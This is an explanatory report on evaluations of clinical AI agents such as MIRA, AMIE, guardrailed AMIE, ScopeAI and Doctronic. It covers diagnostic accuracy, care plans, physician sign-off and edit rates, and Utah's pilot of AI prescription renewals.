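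The trial was not designed to measure resistance to bad advice, so this result is limited evidence against committing first. The AI alone scored 87% on average and the physicians alone 75%, so following the AI more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI is more persuasive when physicians see its answer first. If errors had been planted in half the cases, as in Lahore, this could have made the AI-first group do worse.

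The order also affected the AI. Physicians in the second group pasted in their own assessments with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore them when producing its own assessment. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is a poor second opinion, especially if the doctor takes the agreement as confirmation. This may also help explain why the first version of AI Consult sometimes endorsed a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes.

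Software can avoid this problem by having the AI assess the case without access to the doctor's answer and hiding its result until the doctor has finished. A separate step can then compare the two answers. Everett and colleagues' system attempted this comparison but failed to display it in 10% of the cases where the AI answered after the doctor.

Bad advice can still mislead doctors who commit to an answer first. The dermatology physicians had all recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI contradicted a correct answer with a wrong one, they abandoned their own in 17 of 48 cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved them to the correct side of an important 25% threshold 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.

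Those 38 reversals are about 7% of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't change how often the experts made these reversals, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

If doctors record their own answer first, a clinic can at least count how often they had the right answer and dropped it, which is impossible when they see the AI's answer before forming a view.

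Writing out a whole plan first would use up much of the time the AI saves, so as a compromise the doctor could commit only to the decisions where an error would do most harm. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the doctor might record the diagnosis, the anticoagulant, its dose and the date of the next kidney test before opening the AI's plan for sign-off. A missing kidney test would then stand out, because the doctor's notes would have a date for it and the plan would not.

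## MIRA and AMIE: complete care plans tested in simulation

The doctors in those trials read cases that someone else had written up. MIRA and AMIE gather much of the information themselves, by questioning a patient and choosing tests, and then write a complete plan. In studies published in *Nature* in 2026, both did at least as well as physicians on most measures. An AI played the patients in MIRA's study and actors played them in AMIE's, so neither study involved real patients.

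### How MIRA works through an emergency case

MIRA is an agent, which here means an LLM that can choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. Jakob Kather of Dresden's technical university and colleagues built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It works in a closed copy of a hospital record system, so its orders never reach a ward. Ferber, Kather and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, describe the usual sequence:

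1. History. MIRA questions a second LLM, which plays the patient and knows only what the real patient's notes recorded about the illness and any regular medicines.
2. Examination. MIRA requests a physical examination and receives the findings that the original doctors wrote down.
3. Tests. It chooses from 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests and 176 microbiology tests, and requests scans by type and body region. A result comes back only if the real patient had that test.
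4. Treatment. It prescribes drugs with a dose, frequency and route, and searches a catalogue of 85,257 procedures for any operation the patient needs.
5. Admission. It names a diagnosis and admits the patient to hospital.

In one example, MIRA took a history, ordered blood tests and a chest scan, and diagnosed pneumonia. It then admitted the patient and prescribed their usual medicines and two antibiotics.

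The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a US academic hospital. Each patient had one of eight main diagnoses: appendicitis (148 cases), an inflamed gallbladder (129), a blood clot in the lung (90), diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the bowel; 54), pancreatitis (52), a urinary infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23). Neither MIRA nor the physicians in the comparison had this list to choose from.

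### Diagnosis: 87.8% against 78.1%

Four board-certified physicians with seven to 11 years' experience worked through 311 of the cases, one physician per case. They questioned the same simulated patients as MIRA and had the same tests available. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. An earlier group of four residents and two specialists scored about 72% on the same cases.

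Ferber and colleagues also report how many cases only one side got right, which makes it possible to work out how often both were wrong:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

MIRA was wrong in 38 cases, and the physician was also wrong in 20 of them (53%), although physicians were wrong in only 22% of all cases. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about eight cases. Amoei and colleagues described this problem of overlapping errors with a hypothetical audit, and the overlap is stronger in these real results.

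The overlap matters because MIRA's developers expect doctors to supervise such systems. In a statement from EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden centre where he works, Kather compares AI agents to an aeroplane's autopilot, which takes over routine tasks. But the study tested MIRA and the physicians separately. If these physicians had worked up every case themselves and compared their diagnosis with MIRA's, they would have had the right answer for fewer than half of its mistakes. Seeing MIRA's reasoning might help a physician catch more of them, or might lead the physician to abandon a correct answer. Some of the 20 shared errors may also have occurred because the records contained too little information for anyone to reach the diagnosis.

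MIRA's lead was largest for pneumonia, pancreatitis and urinary infections, at 16 to 19 percentage points, while the two sides were level for pancreatic cancer. Its lead was not statistically significant for any individual condition after correction for testing eight conditions.

### Tests, procedures and drugs

MIRA ordered 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians, a typical difference of seven tests per case. Part of this gap may come from the software. Hospital doctors normally order blood tests in panels, but the physicians in this study had to pick them one at a time from a list of about 250, which is tedious for a person but easy for an LLM.

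The results for scans were more mixed. The physician did better at choosing the scans in the record in 46 cases, and MIRA did better in 22. The physicians did better in all ten of the pancreatitis cases where the two differed. But the physicians also ordered more scans that the original team had not, so MIRA would have exposed patients to less unnecessary radiation.

Across the eight conditions, MIRA requested 115 of the 224 procedures in the records, or 51%, counting close equivalents. The physicians requested 82, or 37%. MIRA did best on appendicitis, where it requested all 37 procedures and the physicians requested 27. For pancreatic cancer, it requested 21 of 73. Doctors may have decided on many of those later in the hospital stay, but a plan with the right diagnosis can still omit much of the treatment the patient later received.

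A board-certified physician checked the 468 prescription orders MIRA wrote for 56 patients. The physician found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts, unsafe opioid prescriptions or doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys, but did find some lesser problems. MIRA prescribed an anti-sickness drug twice for one patient. For another, it correctly started two anticoagulants together but didn't say when to stop one of them.

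This is reassuring, but 56 patients are too few to rule out rare serious errors. By the rule of three used for the Kenyan trial, a type of serious error that never appeared could still affect up to about 5% of patients. The reviewer also marked the dose as incorrect in 11 orders, or 2.4%, and the route as incorrect in 15. Since the same reviewer found no severe prescribing errors, many of these were probably gaps or slips in filling in the form. Still, a doctor approving such a plan would have to check about eight orders per patient to find them.

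### What the peer reviewers objected to

*Nature* published the peer-review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The paper changed considerably in response to several rounds of criticism.

The first draft compared MIRA only with the four residents and two specialists. Reviewers objected that this group could not represent experienced emergency doctors. The authors replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine and that residents provide most of the care in its emergency departments. They also recruited the four board-certified physicians, which largely answers the objection about experience. Adding them doesn't answer another reviewer's complaint that the task suited an AI better than a person because everything happened through a record system.

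Reviewers also worried that the authors had filtered out difficult cases. The authors replied that they had excluded only 26 of the 600 cases they reviewed by hand, because essential evidence was missing, such as a chest X-ray taken at another hospital. But an earlier rule probably mattered more. It admitted patients only if their first diagnosis in the emergency department agreed with the final one, which excluded those whom the original doctors had at first misdiagnosed. Those patients would benefit most from a second opinion.

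Each case also had a single target diagnosis, whereas emergency patients often have several problems or no clear diagnosis. The authors pointed out that the records included the patients' other illnesses, and that some patients took more than 30 drugs. In one case, MIRA treated both the main condition and a dangerously high potassium level in a patient with diabetes. This shows that it could handle a second problem, but the headline accuracy measures only whether it named the target diagnosis.

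All the original patients had been admitted to hospital, so the researchers built 80 more cases to test whether MIRA could send people home. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and nine of the 42 who didn't. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but a hospital that admitted a fifth of the people who could go home would soon run short of beds.

Another criticism was that GPT-4o graded some of the answers and might have favoured an agent built on the same model. Physicians rechecked samples of the grading. On diagnoses, the AI grader and the physician agreed 96.5% of the time, and the paper found no sign that the grader's mistakes helped either side. Many of the other scores came from simple matching rules that involved no AI judgement.

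The reviewers' criticism about home medicines was better founded. The scoring at first gave doctors no credit for writing "continue home meds", a common shorthand in emergency departments. Even after the authors gave full credit for it, MIRA recorded 95.2% of the patients' regular medicines and the board-certified physicians 12.5%. The authors now present the result as a measure of complete paperwork, which busy doctors often leave to the ward, and no longer as evidence of better clinical judgement.

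One reviewer called the simulated patient a "perfect historian" because its answers came from a tidy account that a doctor had written afterwards. The researchers checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis. They also tested six altered versions of the patient, including ones who were anxious, convinced they were healthy, or able to speak only French or German, and told the reviewer that MIRA's performance had not declined. But accuracy on 80 cases was 94% with the ordinary patient and between 84% and 92% with the altered ones. Across the six tests, 41 diagnoses went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. No single drop was significant after correction for multiple tests, but accuracy fell in all six.

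### AMIE: one agent to talk and another to plan

AMIE, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, began as a system for diagnosis by text chat. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) extended it to treatment over several visits. They divided the work between two agents because a patient in a chat expects a reply within seconds, but a good plan takes longer.

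The dialogue agent talks to the patient. Before each reply, it decides what to ask or explain, drafts a message and revises it. It also carries a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan from one visit to the next.

The planning agent works in the background:

1. It writes up to five search queries and uses them to find relevant documents among 627 clinical guidelines, typically about six.
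2. It drafts four different plans without waiting for the documents.
3. It reads the documents in full, analyses the patient, sets goals for treatment and merges the drafts into one plan.
4. It attaches guideline references to the steps in the plan, so that a reader can look them up.

The references make a plan easier to check, but only for the steps it contains. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), the *Nature* version of the study, includes a sample 14-step plan for a patient with a suspected adrenal tumour that raises blood pressure. Most of the steps have references. The authors note that the plan leaves out genetic testing, which might have been appropriate, and does not explicitly consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency.

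### AMIE and 21 primary care physicians

Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada. Trained actors played patients in 100 scenarios covering heart, lung, digestive, neurological, and gynaecological or urological problems. Each scenario ran over three text-chat visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment at each return visit. The same actor completed each scenario once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which were AMIE's.

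At the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the physicians'. The difference was no longer significant at the second and third visits. AMIE kept its lead on two other measures:

| Favourable ratings, AMIE and physicians | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment precise enough | 94% and 67% | 90% and 70% | 91% and 70% |
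| Treatment in line with guidelines | 89% and 75% | 91% and 76% | 93% and 81% |

The physicians did slightly better on a few measures, such as avoiding inappropriate tests at follow-up, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Palepu and colleagues call AMIE's plans "non-inferior", which usually means that researchers decided in advance how much worse a result could be and still qualify. They describe tests for differences but no such limit, so it is safer to say that they didn't detect AMIE doing worse on any measure.

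The AI's lead on precision may shrink in a clinic. The physicians typed their plans as free text, so they could write "start an antibiotic", whereas prescribing software would have made them enter a drug and a dose. Most doctors are also not used to seeing patients by text chat. On the other hand, the visits were only a day or two apart instead of weeks or months, so the physicians could remember each case more easily.

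A separate test, RxQA, measured knowledge of medicines. Gemini, the model behind AMIE, drafted 600 multiple-choice questions from US and UK drug references, and pharmacists revised them and rated their difficulty. Physicians and AMIE answered each question twice, first without and then with access to drug information.

| Questions | Access to drug information | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
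| Easier (282) | No | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| Easier (282) | Yes | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder (318) | No | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Harder (318) | Yes | 57.9% | 47.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. AMIE's lead was significant only on the harder questions. AMIE had to find the right drug entry itself, while the physicians received it with the question, so the comparison if anything put AMIE at a disadvantage. The researchers also kept only questions that Gemini could not answer without looking them up, which makes the test harder than everyday prescribing. Still, AMIE got about two in five of the harder questions wrong with the reference available, so a clinic could not assume that a plan is right about a drug just because the AI had access to the correct page.

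### Is a plan good because it follows the guidelines?

Both studies treat agreement with guidelines as a sign of quality, with good reason. Guidelines summarise more evidence than any one doctor can read, and many failures of care are simple lapses that a reminder can prevent, as at Penda's clinics in Kenya.

However, the measure suited AMIE particularly well. The scenario writers built each case around a pair of UK guidelines and wrote a model plan to match. AMIE could read hundreds of pages of those guidelines in about a minute. The physicians had access to the same documents, but they had a patient waiting in the chat. They also practised in India and Canada, and a doctor who followed sound Canadian advice could have lost marks where it differed from the UK guidelines.

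MIRA's results show another way a guideline score can mislead. Ferber and colleagues made 495 comparisons between its treatments and those of the board-certified physicians. MIRA followed current guidelines in 81% and the physicians in 50%. Nearly two-thirds of that gap came from pain relief, which MIRA prescribed as recommended in 86% of the relevant comparisons and the physicians in 33%. Doctors probably follow pain-relief guidelines more often in practice. According to the peer-review file, the treatment that the real patients had received generally agreed well with those guidelines. The physicians in the study had no patient in pain in front of them and no nurse to remind them.

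MIRA's lead over the physicians on antibiotics is harder to explain away. MIRA followed the guidelines for 78% of urinary infections, while the physicians followed them for 22%. The physicians did slightly better for inflamed gallbladders, but the difference was not significant.

Eric Topol worries about the opposite failure, an AI that adheres to guidelines too closely. Guidelines mostly describe typical patients with one main condition. For the 74-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, a plan that followed a separate guideline for each of his conditions could mean more tablets and blood tests than he is willing to manage, even though every line of it would have a reference. Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines often don't fit individual practices and that experienced clinicians depart from them more often than novices do.

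A score that counts every departure from a guideline as an error therefore can't distinguish an expert's judgement from a beginner's oversight, and it could push developers to train that judgement out of their systems. The AMIE study partly addressed this. AMIE and the physicians were asked to say whether they had deliberately departed from a guideline and how. Raters could give full marks for a departure with a sound reason, and deduct marks from a plan that followed a guideline that didn't fit the patient.

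### Liver cancer: when matching the AI went with longer or shorter survival

A study published in *PLOS Medicine* in January 2026 looked at survival rather than just ratings. It compared LLM treatment advice with the treatment that 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer had received. Treatment that matched the advice was associated with longer survival among patients with early-stage cancer but shorter survival among those with late-stage cancer.

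The way the disease develops helps explain this difference. Liver cancer usually grows in a liver that is already damaged, so a treatment that attacks the tumour can also destroy what liver function remains. In the early stages, most patients can tolerate standard treatment, and the size and number of tumours largely determine the choice. Later, more depends on how well the liver still works and how strong the patient is. The LLMs gave more weight to the tumour and the doctors gave more to the liver, so their advice differed most in the later stages.

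Longer survival among patients with early cancer whose treatment matched an LLM's recommendation doesn't show that following the LLM lengthens life. Suppose an AI recommends surgery for 100 patients with early tumours. Surgeons operate on the 80 who are fit enough and offer the 20 frail ones a gentler treatment. The 80 will probably live longer, but they were healthier to begin with. The frail patients might have died even sooner if their doctors had followed the AI.

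The late-stage result doesn't prove that the advice was harmful either. If an AI recommended drug treatment for nearly everyone with advanced cancer, doctors might depart from it mainly for patients strong enough for more aggressive treatment. Those patients would live longer than the ones whose treatment matched the advice, whether or not the advice was good. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age and liver tests, but doctors also respond to unrecorded factors, including how a patient looks and what they want.

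Nobody in the study received treatment because an LLM had recommended it. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers would have to randomise doctors or patients to receive it, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did. MIRA's scores for tests and procedures call for the same caution, because they measure agreement with what one hospital did, and the hospital may sometimes have been wrong.

### Which limits newer models could remove

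The tested versions of MIRA and AMIE used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best available models. The AMIE supplement gives an idea of how much this matters. It reports a rerun of all 100 scenarios in which one AI played the patient and another rated the results. The version of AMIE tested against physicians produced an appropriate plan at 72.3% of visits. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a basic prompt and no planning agent, did so at 95.0%. Adding the full AMIE system to the newer model brought no improvement, with appropriate plans at 93.7% of visits.

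The rater was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have favoured its own style. In another of the supplement's tests, an AI judge preferred AI-written plans to the model plans on average 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the criterion. Even so, the gain is large enough to suggest that much of AMIE's elaborate planning compensated for a weaker model. The guideline references would still be worth keeping because they help a doctor check the plan.

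Better models could also reduce wrong doses, duplicate prescriptions and missed scans. They could read X-rays directly, whereas MIRA depended on a radiologist's written report. A doctor would still need to check their plans.

No model can remove the limits that come from how the systems were evaluated. In MIRA's simulation, a test result existed only if a real doctor had ordered the test, so the original team's judgement shaped what MIRA could discover. The cases had known answers, and the simulated patients never got worse because of a bad decision. Nobody examined a patient to judge the finished plan, whereas the physicians in Kano did. One limit could get worse with newer models. MIMIC-IV is open to approved researchers, and the authors concede that some of its records may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The later a model is trained, the more chance it has had to learn from the cases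 and papers about them.

A hospital could learn more by running such a system in shadow mode, as Penda did, on every emergency patient for a month, including those with vague symptoms and those whose first diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Reviewers would compare the AI's plans with what happened next. AMIE has had a first test outside simulation, in a small study described in the supplement. It took histories from real urgent-care patients and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. Safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, and blinded raters found its plans similar in quality to the physicians'. Each patient had only one visit, and the doctors remained in charge of treatment. Google has also built a version of AMIE that cannot give a patient its plan until a physician approves it.

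## Guardrailed AMIE: doctors approving plans drafted by AI

Guardrailed AMIE is Google's approval-only version of AMIE. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) designed it around the rule that a licensed professional must remain accountable for any diagnosis or treatment plan a patient receives. They directly test sign-off, the fourth of the five outputs for the man with atrial fibrillation.

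### How the work is divided

1. The AI interviews the patient by text chat. It may ask anything, but it may not give individual medical advice, which means a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.
2. A second AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice.
3. The AI summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and tells the patient that a physician will receive the conversation.
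4. A third agent writes a note in four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements, an assessment with a list of possible diagnoses, and a management plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician reviews the case later, on a screen that shows the transcript beside the note and the message. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

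Under these rules AMIE could ask the 74-year-old man whether he takes ibuprofen, but advice to stop taking it would have to wait for the doctor.

### The simulated trial

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients, often with some oversight from a physician. The other had 20 early-career primary care physicians. Both groups worked under the same ban on advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then acted as overseers, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each draft, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

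| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps covered by the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

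An AI grader scored the diagnoses and next steps. AMIE scored highest on both, but its plans covered fewer than 40% of the steps in the scenarios' model answers. Some of those steps may have been optional.

The comparison is weak evidence of how good these clinicians are in practice. They had no training in this way of working, and doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses with the patient as they go. Vedadi and colleagues, whose study was funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet, acknowledge that the workflow suits an AI and probably understates the clinicians' ability. How the overseers handled the drafts is more informative.

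### What the overseers changed

Overseers edited the drafts heavily. They saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan section in half of AMIE's cases and about 60% of the clinicians' cases. In both groups, they often added an urgent test or a referral to a higher level of care. They also shortened AMIE's drafts a lot, for example by deleting its explanation for how it ranked the diagnoses.

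These edits did not reliably help. The independent raters found that editing improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases (four of 60) and reduced it in 21.7% (13 of 60). Edits improved the physicians' diagnoses in 20% of cases, and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 16.7%. In AMIE's plans, edits tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up better.

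Two things could explain why doctors' edits sometimes lowered the ratings of AMIE's drafts. A draft that starts out good has more room to get worse than to get better, and overseers and raters may have wanted different things from a note. In interviews, overseers described editing with the patient, other clinicians and the billing office in mind, while the raters had a model answer to compare the note with. Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't separate them from the simpler possibility that the overseers were sometimes wrong. It therefore doesn't show that doctors should leave AMIE's drafts alone, although Emanuel and colleagues' argument against having doctors correct a stronger AI would support doing so.

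The raters also criticized the overseers' decisions, which they considered appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. In 43.3% of cases, they thought the overseer had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7%, they thought there was too little information to send one.

Vedadi and colleagues found that overseers consistently corrected details in AMIE's notes that didn't match the conversation. About one in eight notes contained such a detail, a rate similar to or lower than the clinicians'. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Overseers could check the notes against the transcript, but they had no such original for the plan, and their edits to the plan were much less dependable. Sign-off may therefore be a good check on the AI's account of the patient but a weaker one on its proposed treatment.

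### Where the saved time comes from

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. At that rate, a doctor with time for 12 consultations could review 20 drafts. The consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study. Text chats also include a lot of waiting for people to type, so the time saved compared with an ordinary visit could be smaller.

Most of the time saved must have come from handing over the interview, because overseers spent slightly longer on AMIE's drafts than on the clinicians'. This was probably because AMIE wrote more, and overseers described the editing as mentally demanding. Some of the saving may also reflect checks that were too light, given how often the raters thought a message needed different editing.

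Better drafts do not necessarily take less time to check properly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on patients with chronic conditions. They rated the drafts close to their own usual standard and changed only 8.3% of the content on average. Reviewing took as long as before, because they were responsible for the result and still verified all of it. The study is tiny, but the same reasoning applies to any document a doctor has to vouch for. If a clinic's doctors approve plans faster as the AI improves, they are probably reading less of each one.

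*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which physicians took longest to edit messages that involved clinical interpretation. Scheduling changes took less time each but more in total, because they were so common. A care plan consists largely of clinical interpretation, so time savings measured on routine messages are a poor guide to the savings on care plans.

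### One hundred real patients in Boston

The overseers in the simulated trial knew that no patient would receive their messages. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the small urgent-care study in which AMIE talked to real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *The Lancet* has since published the paper, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

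The patients were adults who had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint that clinic staff did not consider an emergency. The researchers excluded people with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint, and anyone without a laptop or similar device. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and their doctor was meant to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them saw the doctor. Everyone used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group.

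This version of AMIE was less restricted than the guardrailed one. At the end of the chat, it told patients their possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, before any doctor had approved the list. For protection, a physician watched every chat live by screen-sharing and could interrupt. These supervisors had instructions to stop a chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

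Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. By the rule of three, the true rate of safety stops could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot for a busy clinic. Supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. In two of the three cases that Brodeur and colleagues describe, the supervisor filled a gap that someone skimming a transcript afterwards could easily have missed.

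AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but the researchers kept it for analysis and did not show it to the patient or the doctor. The blinded raters found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety between AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans, but they judged the doctors' plans significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and cost-effective (p = 0.004).

The doctors had the advantage of having met the patient and knowing what their clinic could arrange, whereas AMIE worked from a chat and had no connection to the clinic's records. Many of the doctors had also read AMIE's transcript, with its list of possible diagnoses, before making their own plans, so the two sets of plans were not fully independent. In 57% of 44 visits where they had read the transcript, the doctors said it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

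The result on cost is consistent with *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), which found that the tests and referrals LLMs recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. A doctor approving an AI's plan therefore has to look for things to remove as well as things to add. In the simulated trial, raters thought that overseers' edits made AMIE's choice of tests worse, but a clinic on a budget might have welcomed any edits that removed tests.

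The Boston study is encouraging about AMIE as an interviewer. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and some compared AMIE's summaries to those of a third-year medical student. But the study did not test sign-off, because no doctor had to approve AMIE's plans. It also did not show that AMIE saves physicians time, since each patient needed one physician to watch the chat and usually another to run the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Delays in sending the transcripts explain part of this, but doctors may also not read the documents they are sent.

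### Is it like supervising a junior colleague?

Vedadi and colleagues modelled their system on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They asked ten physicians to help design the review screen and told them to think of the AI as a resident checking in by text. Because sign-off resembles supervision that doctors already do, it feels familiar to them, and they might trust it more than they should.

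A supervisor usually knows the person whose work they are checking. After a few months, a senior doctor might learn that a resident is careful with doses but misses heart murmurs. They can then read that resident's prescriptions quickly and listen to the patient's heart themselves. In the simulated trial, the overseers couldn't use this kind of knowledge because they didn't know whether a draft came from AMIE. Blinding made the comparison fair, but it also prevented the trial from showing how well doctors would review AMIE's work once they were familiar with it. They might learn to check its follow-up advice closely, or they might stop checking after seeing 50 good drafts.

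What they learn may also go out of date. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced the model behind AMIE with a faster one because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality and may have been right. But when a supplier updates a model, the clinic should tell the supervisor to start watching closely again, as a hospital would if it swapped one resident for another halfway through a rotation.

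If a resident's plan looks odd, the supervising doctor can also ask how the patient looked or go and see the patient. AMIE's overseers could only send the message or request another consultation. In interviews they asked for more options, such as calling the patient, ordering a blood test or sending an ambulance. Clinics could add all of these fairly easily.

The AI is easier to supervise than a new resident in one respect, because a developer can test it on thousands of cases before it sees a patient and then give reviewers a list of its known weaknesses. The list would have to come from tests on the exact version in use, and it would cover only the kinds of error that someone had thought to test for.

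The analogy is weakest on the number of cases per reviewer. Residents work at human speed, and a senior doctor who supervises several of them sees different mistakes from each. An AI can draft plans as fast as patients arrive, and a weakness in the model will recur in every similar case. If the model tends to leave out the repeat kidney test, a doctor who reviews 20 of its plans a day may come to see the test's absence as normal.

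### Services already working this way

Companies already sell similar care. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, a virtual clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments. Clinicians then review the transcript and see the patient themselves, and a physician must explicitly approve every prescription. The paper also describes Mo, a chat service from the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. This keeps a doctor closely involved in the conversation, but the service can grow only as fast as it can find doctors.

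ScopeAI, a system from the Californian company Akido, comes closer to guardrailed AMIE. HIT Consultant (2025) describes a visit in which a medical assistant sees the patient and ScopeAI suggests what to ask. ScopeAI then drafts a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a reason for each decision. A physician reviews and changes the draft before any orders go through, according to Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI*. In July 2026 Akido (2026) announced that it was building an "AI-native health system". Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, reports an expansion across 100 clinics, virtual care and field medicine, serving a million patients in California, New York City and Rhode Island.

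One physician can oversee a team of assistants, and the larger the team, the less time the physician has to check each plan. Web Summit says a visit lasts 45 minutes. If four assistants worked at once, for example, a plan would reach the physician about every 11 minutes, and with ten assistants, every four and a half. The physician would also be the only person in the process qualified to judge the plan, since medical assistants are not trained to diagnose. A nurse practitioner in their place might notice something ScopeAI had overlooked.

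There appear to be no published figures on how often Akido's physicians change ScopeAI's drafts, how long they spend on each one or how many errors they miss. That is a serious gap for a system on this scale. Akido presumably has much of the data, since its software stores both the draft and the final orders.

Other companies have published figures that are less reassuring than they sound. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* reports that the company's AI matched the clinician's first diagnosis in 81% of cases and the clinician's treatment plan in 99%. If both figures cover the same cases, the plans matched despite different first diagnoses in at least 18% of them. That can be reasonable, since rest and fluids suit many illnesses, but it can also mean that the researchers used a loose standard for matching plans. The agreement rates also don't show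 how often the AI and the clinician were both wrong.

Edit rates have a similar problem. If doctors correct 5% of an AI's drafts, perhaps only 5% were faulty and the doctors caught them all. Or perhaps 20% were faulty and the doctors caught a quarter of them, leaving 15% of patients with a faulty plan. Edit rates also include changes that don't correct errors. When doctors revised AI-written answers to patients in *Editing with AI* (2025), much of their editing adapted generic text to local practice and to what patients expected.

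To tell these situations apart, a service needs to know how often its doctors catch errors in the drafts. It could have a second physician review a random sample of signed plans, starting from the transcript and without seeing the draft. It could also plant errors, as the Lahore researchers did. Each week it could add a few altered drafts to the queue and intercept them before they reached a patient. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as leaving the kidney test out of a plan for an anticoagulant.

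## Utah's prescription renewals: an AI acting within fixed limits

At K Health and Akido, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. Utah has agreed to let another company, Doctronic, remove that step in stages. Doctronic runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In January 2026 the state announced that the company's AI could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce news release, 2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The pilot is a real example of the fifth output for the man with atrial fibrillation, an action within set limits.

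### What the contract allows

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so that companies can test AI products, provided that the regulator of the profession concerned agrees, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing. The contract is the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025, for 12 months.

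The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is one of about 190 on an attached list. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, which the law restricts because people may misuse it.

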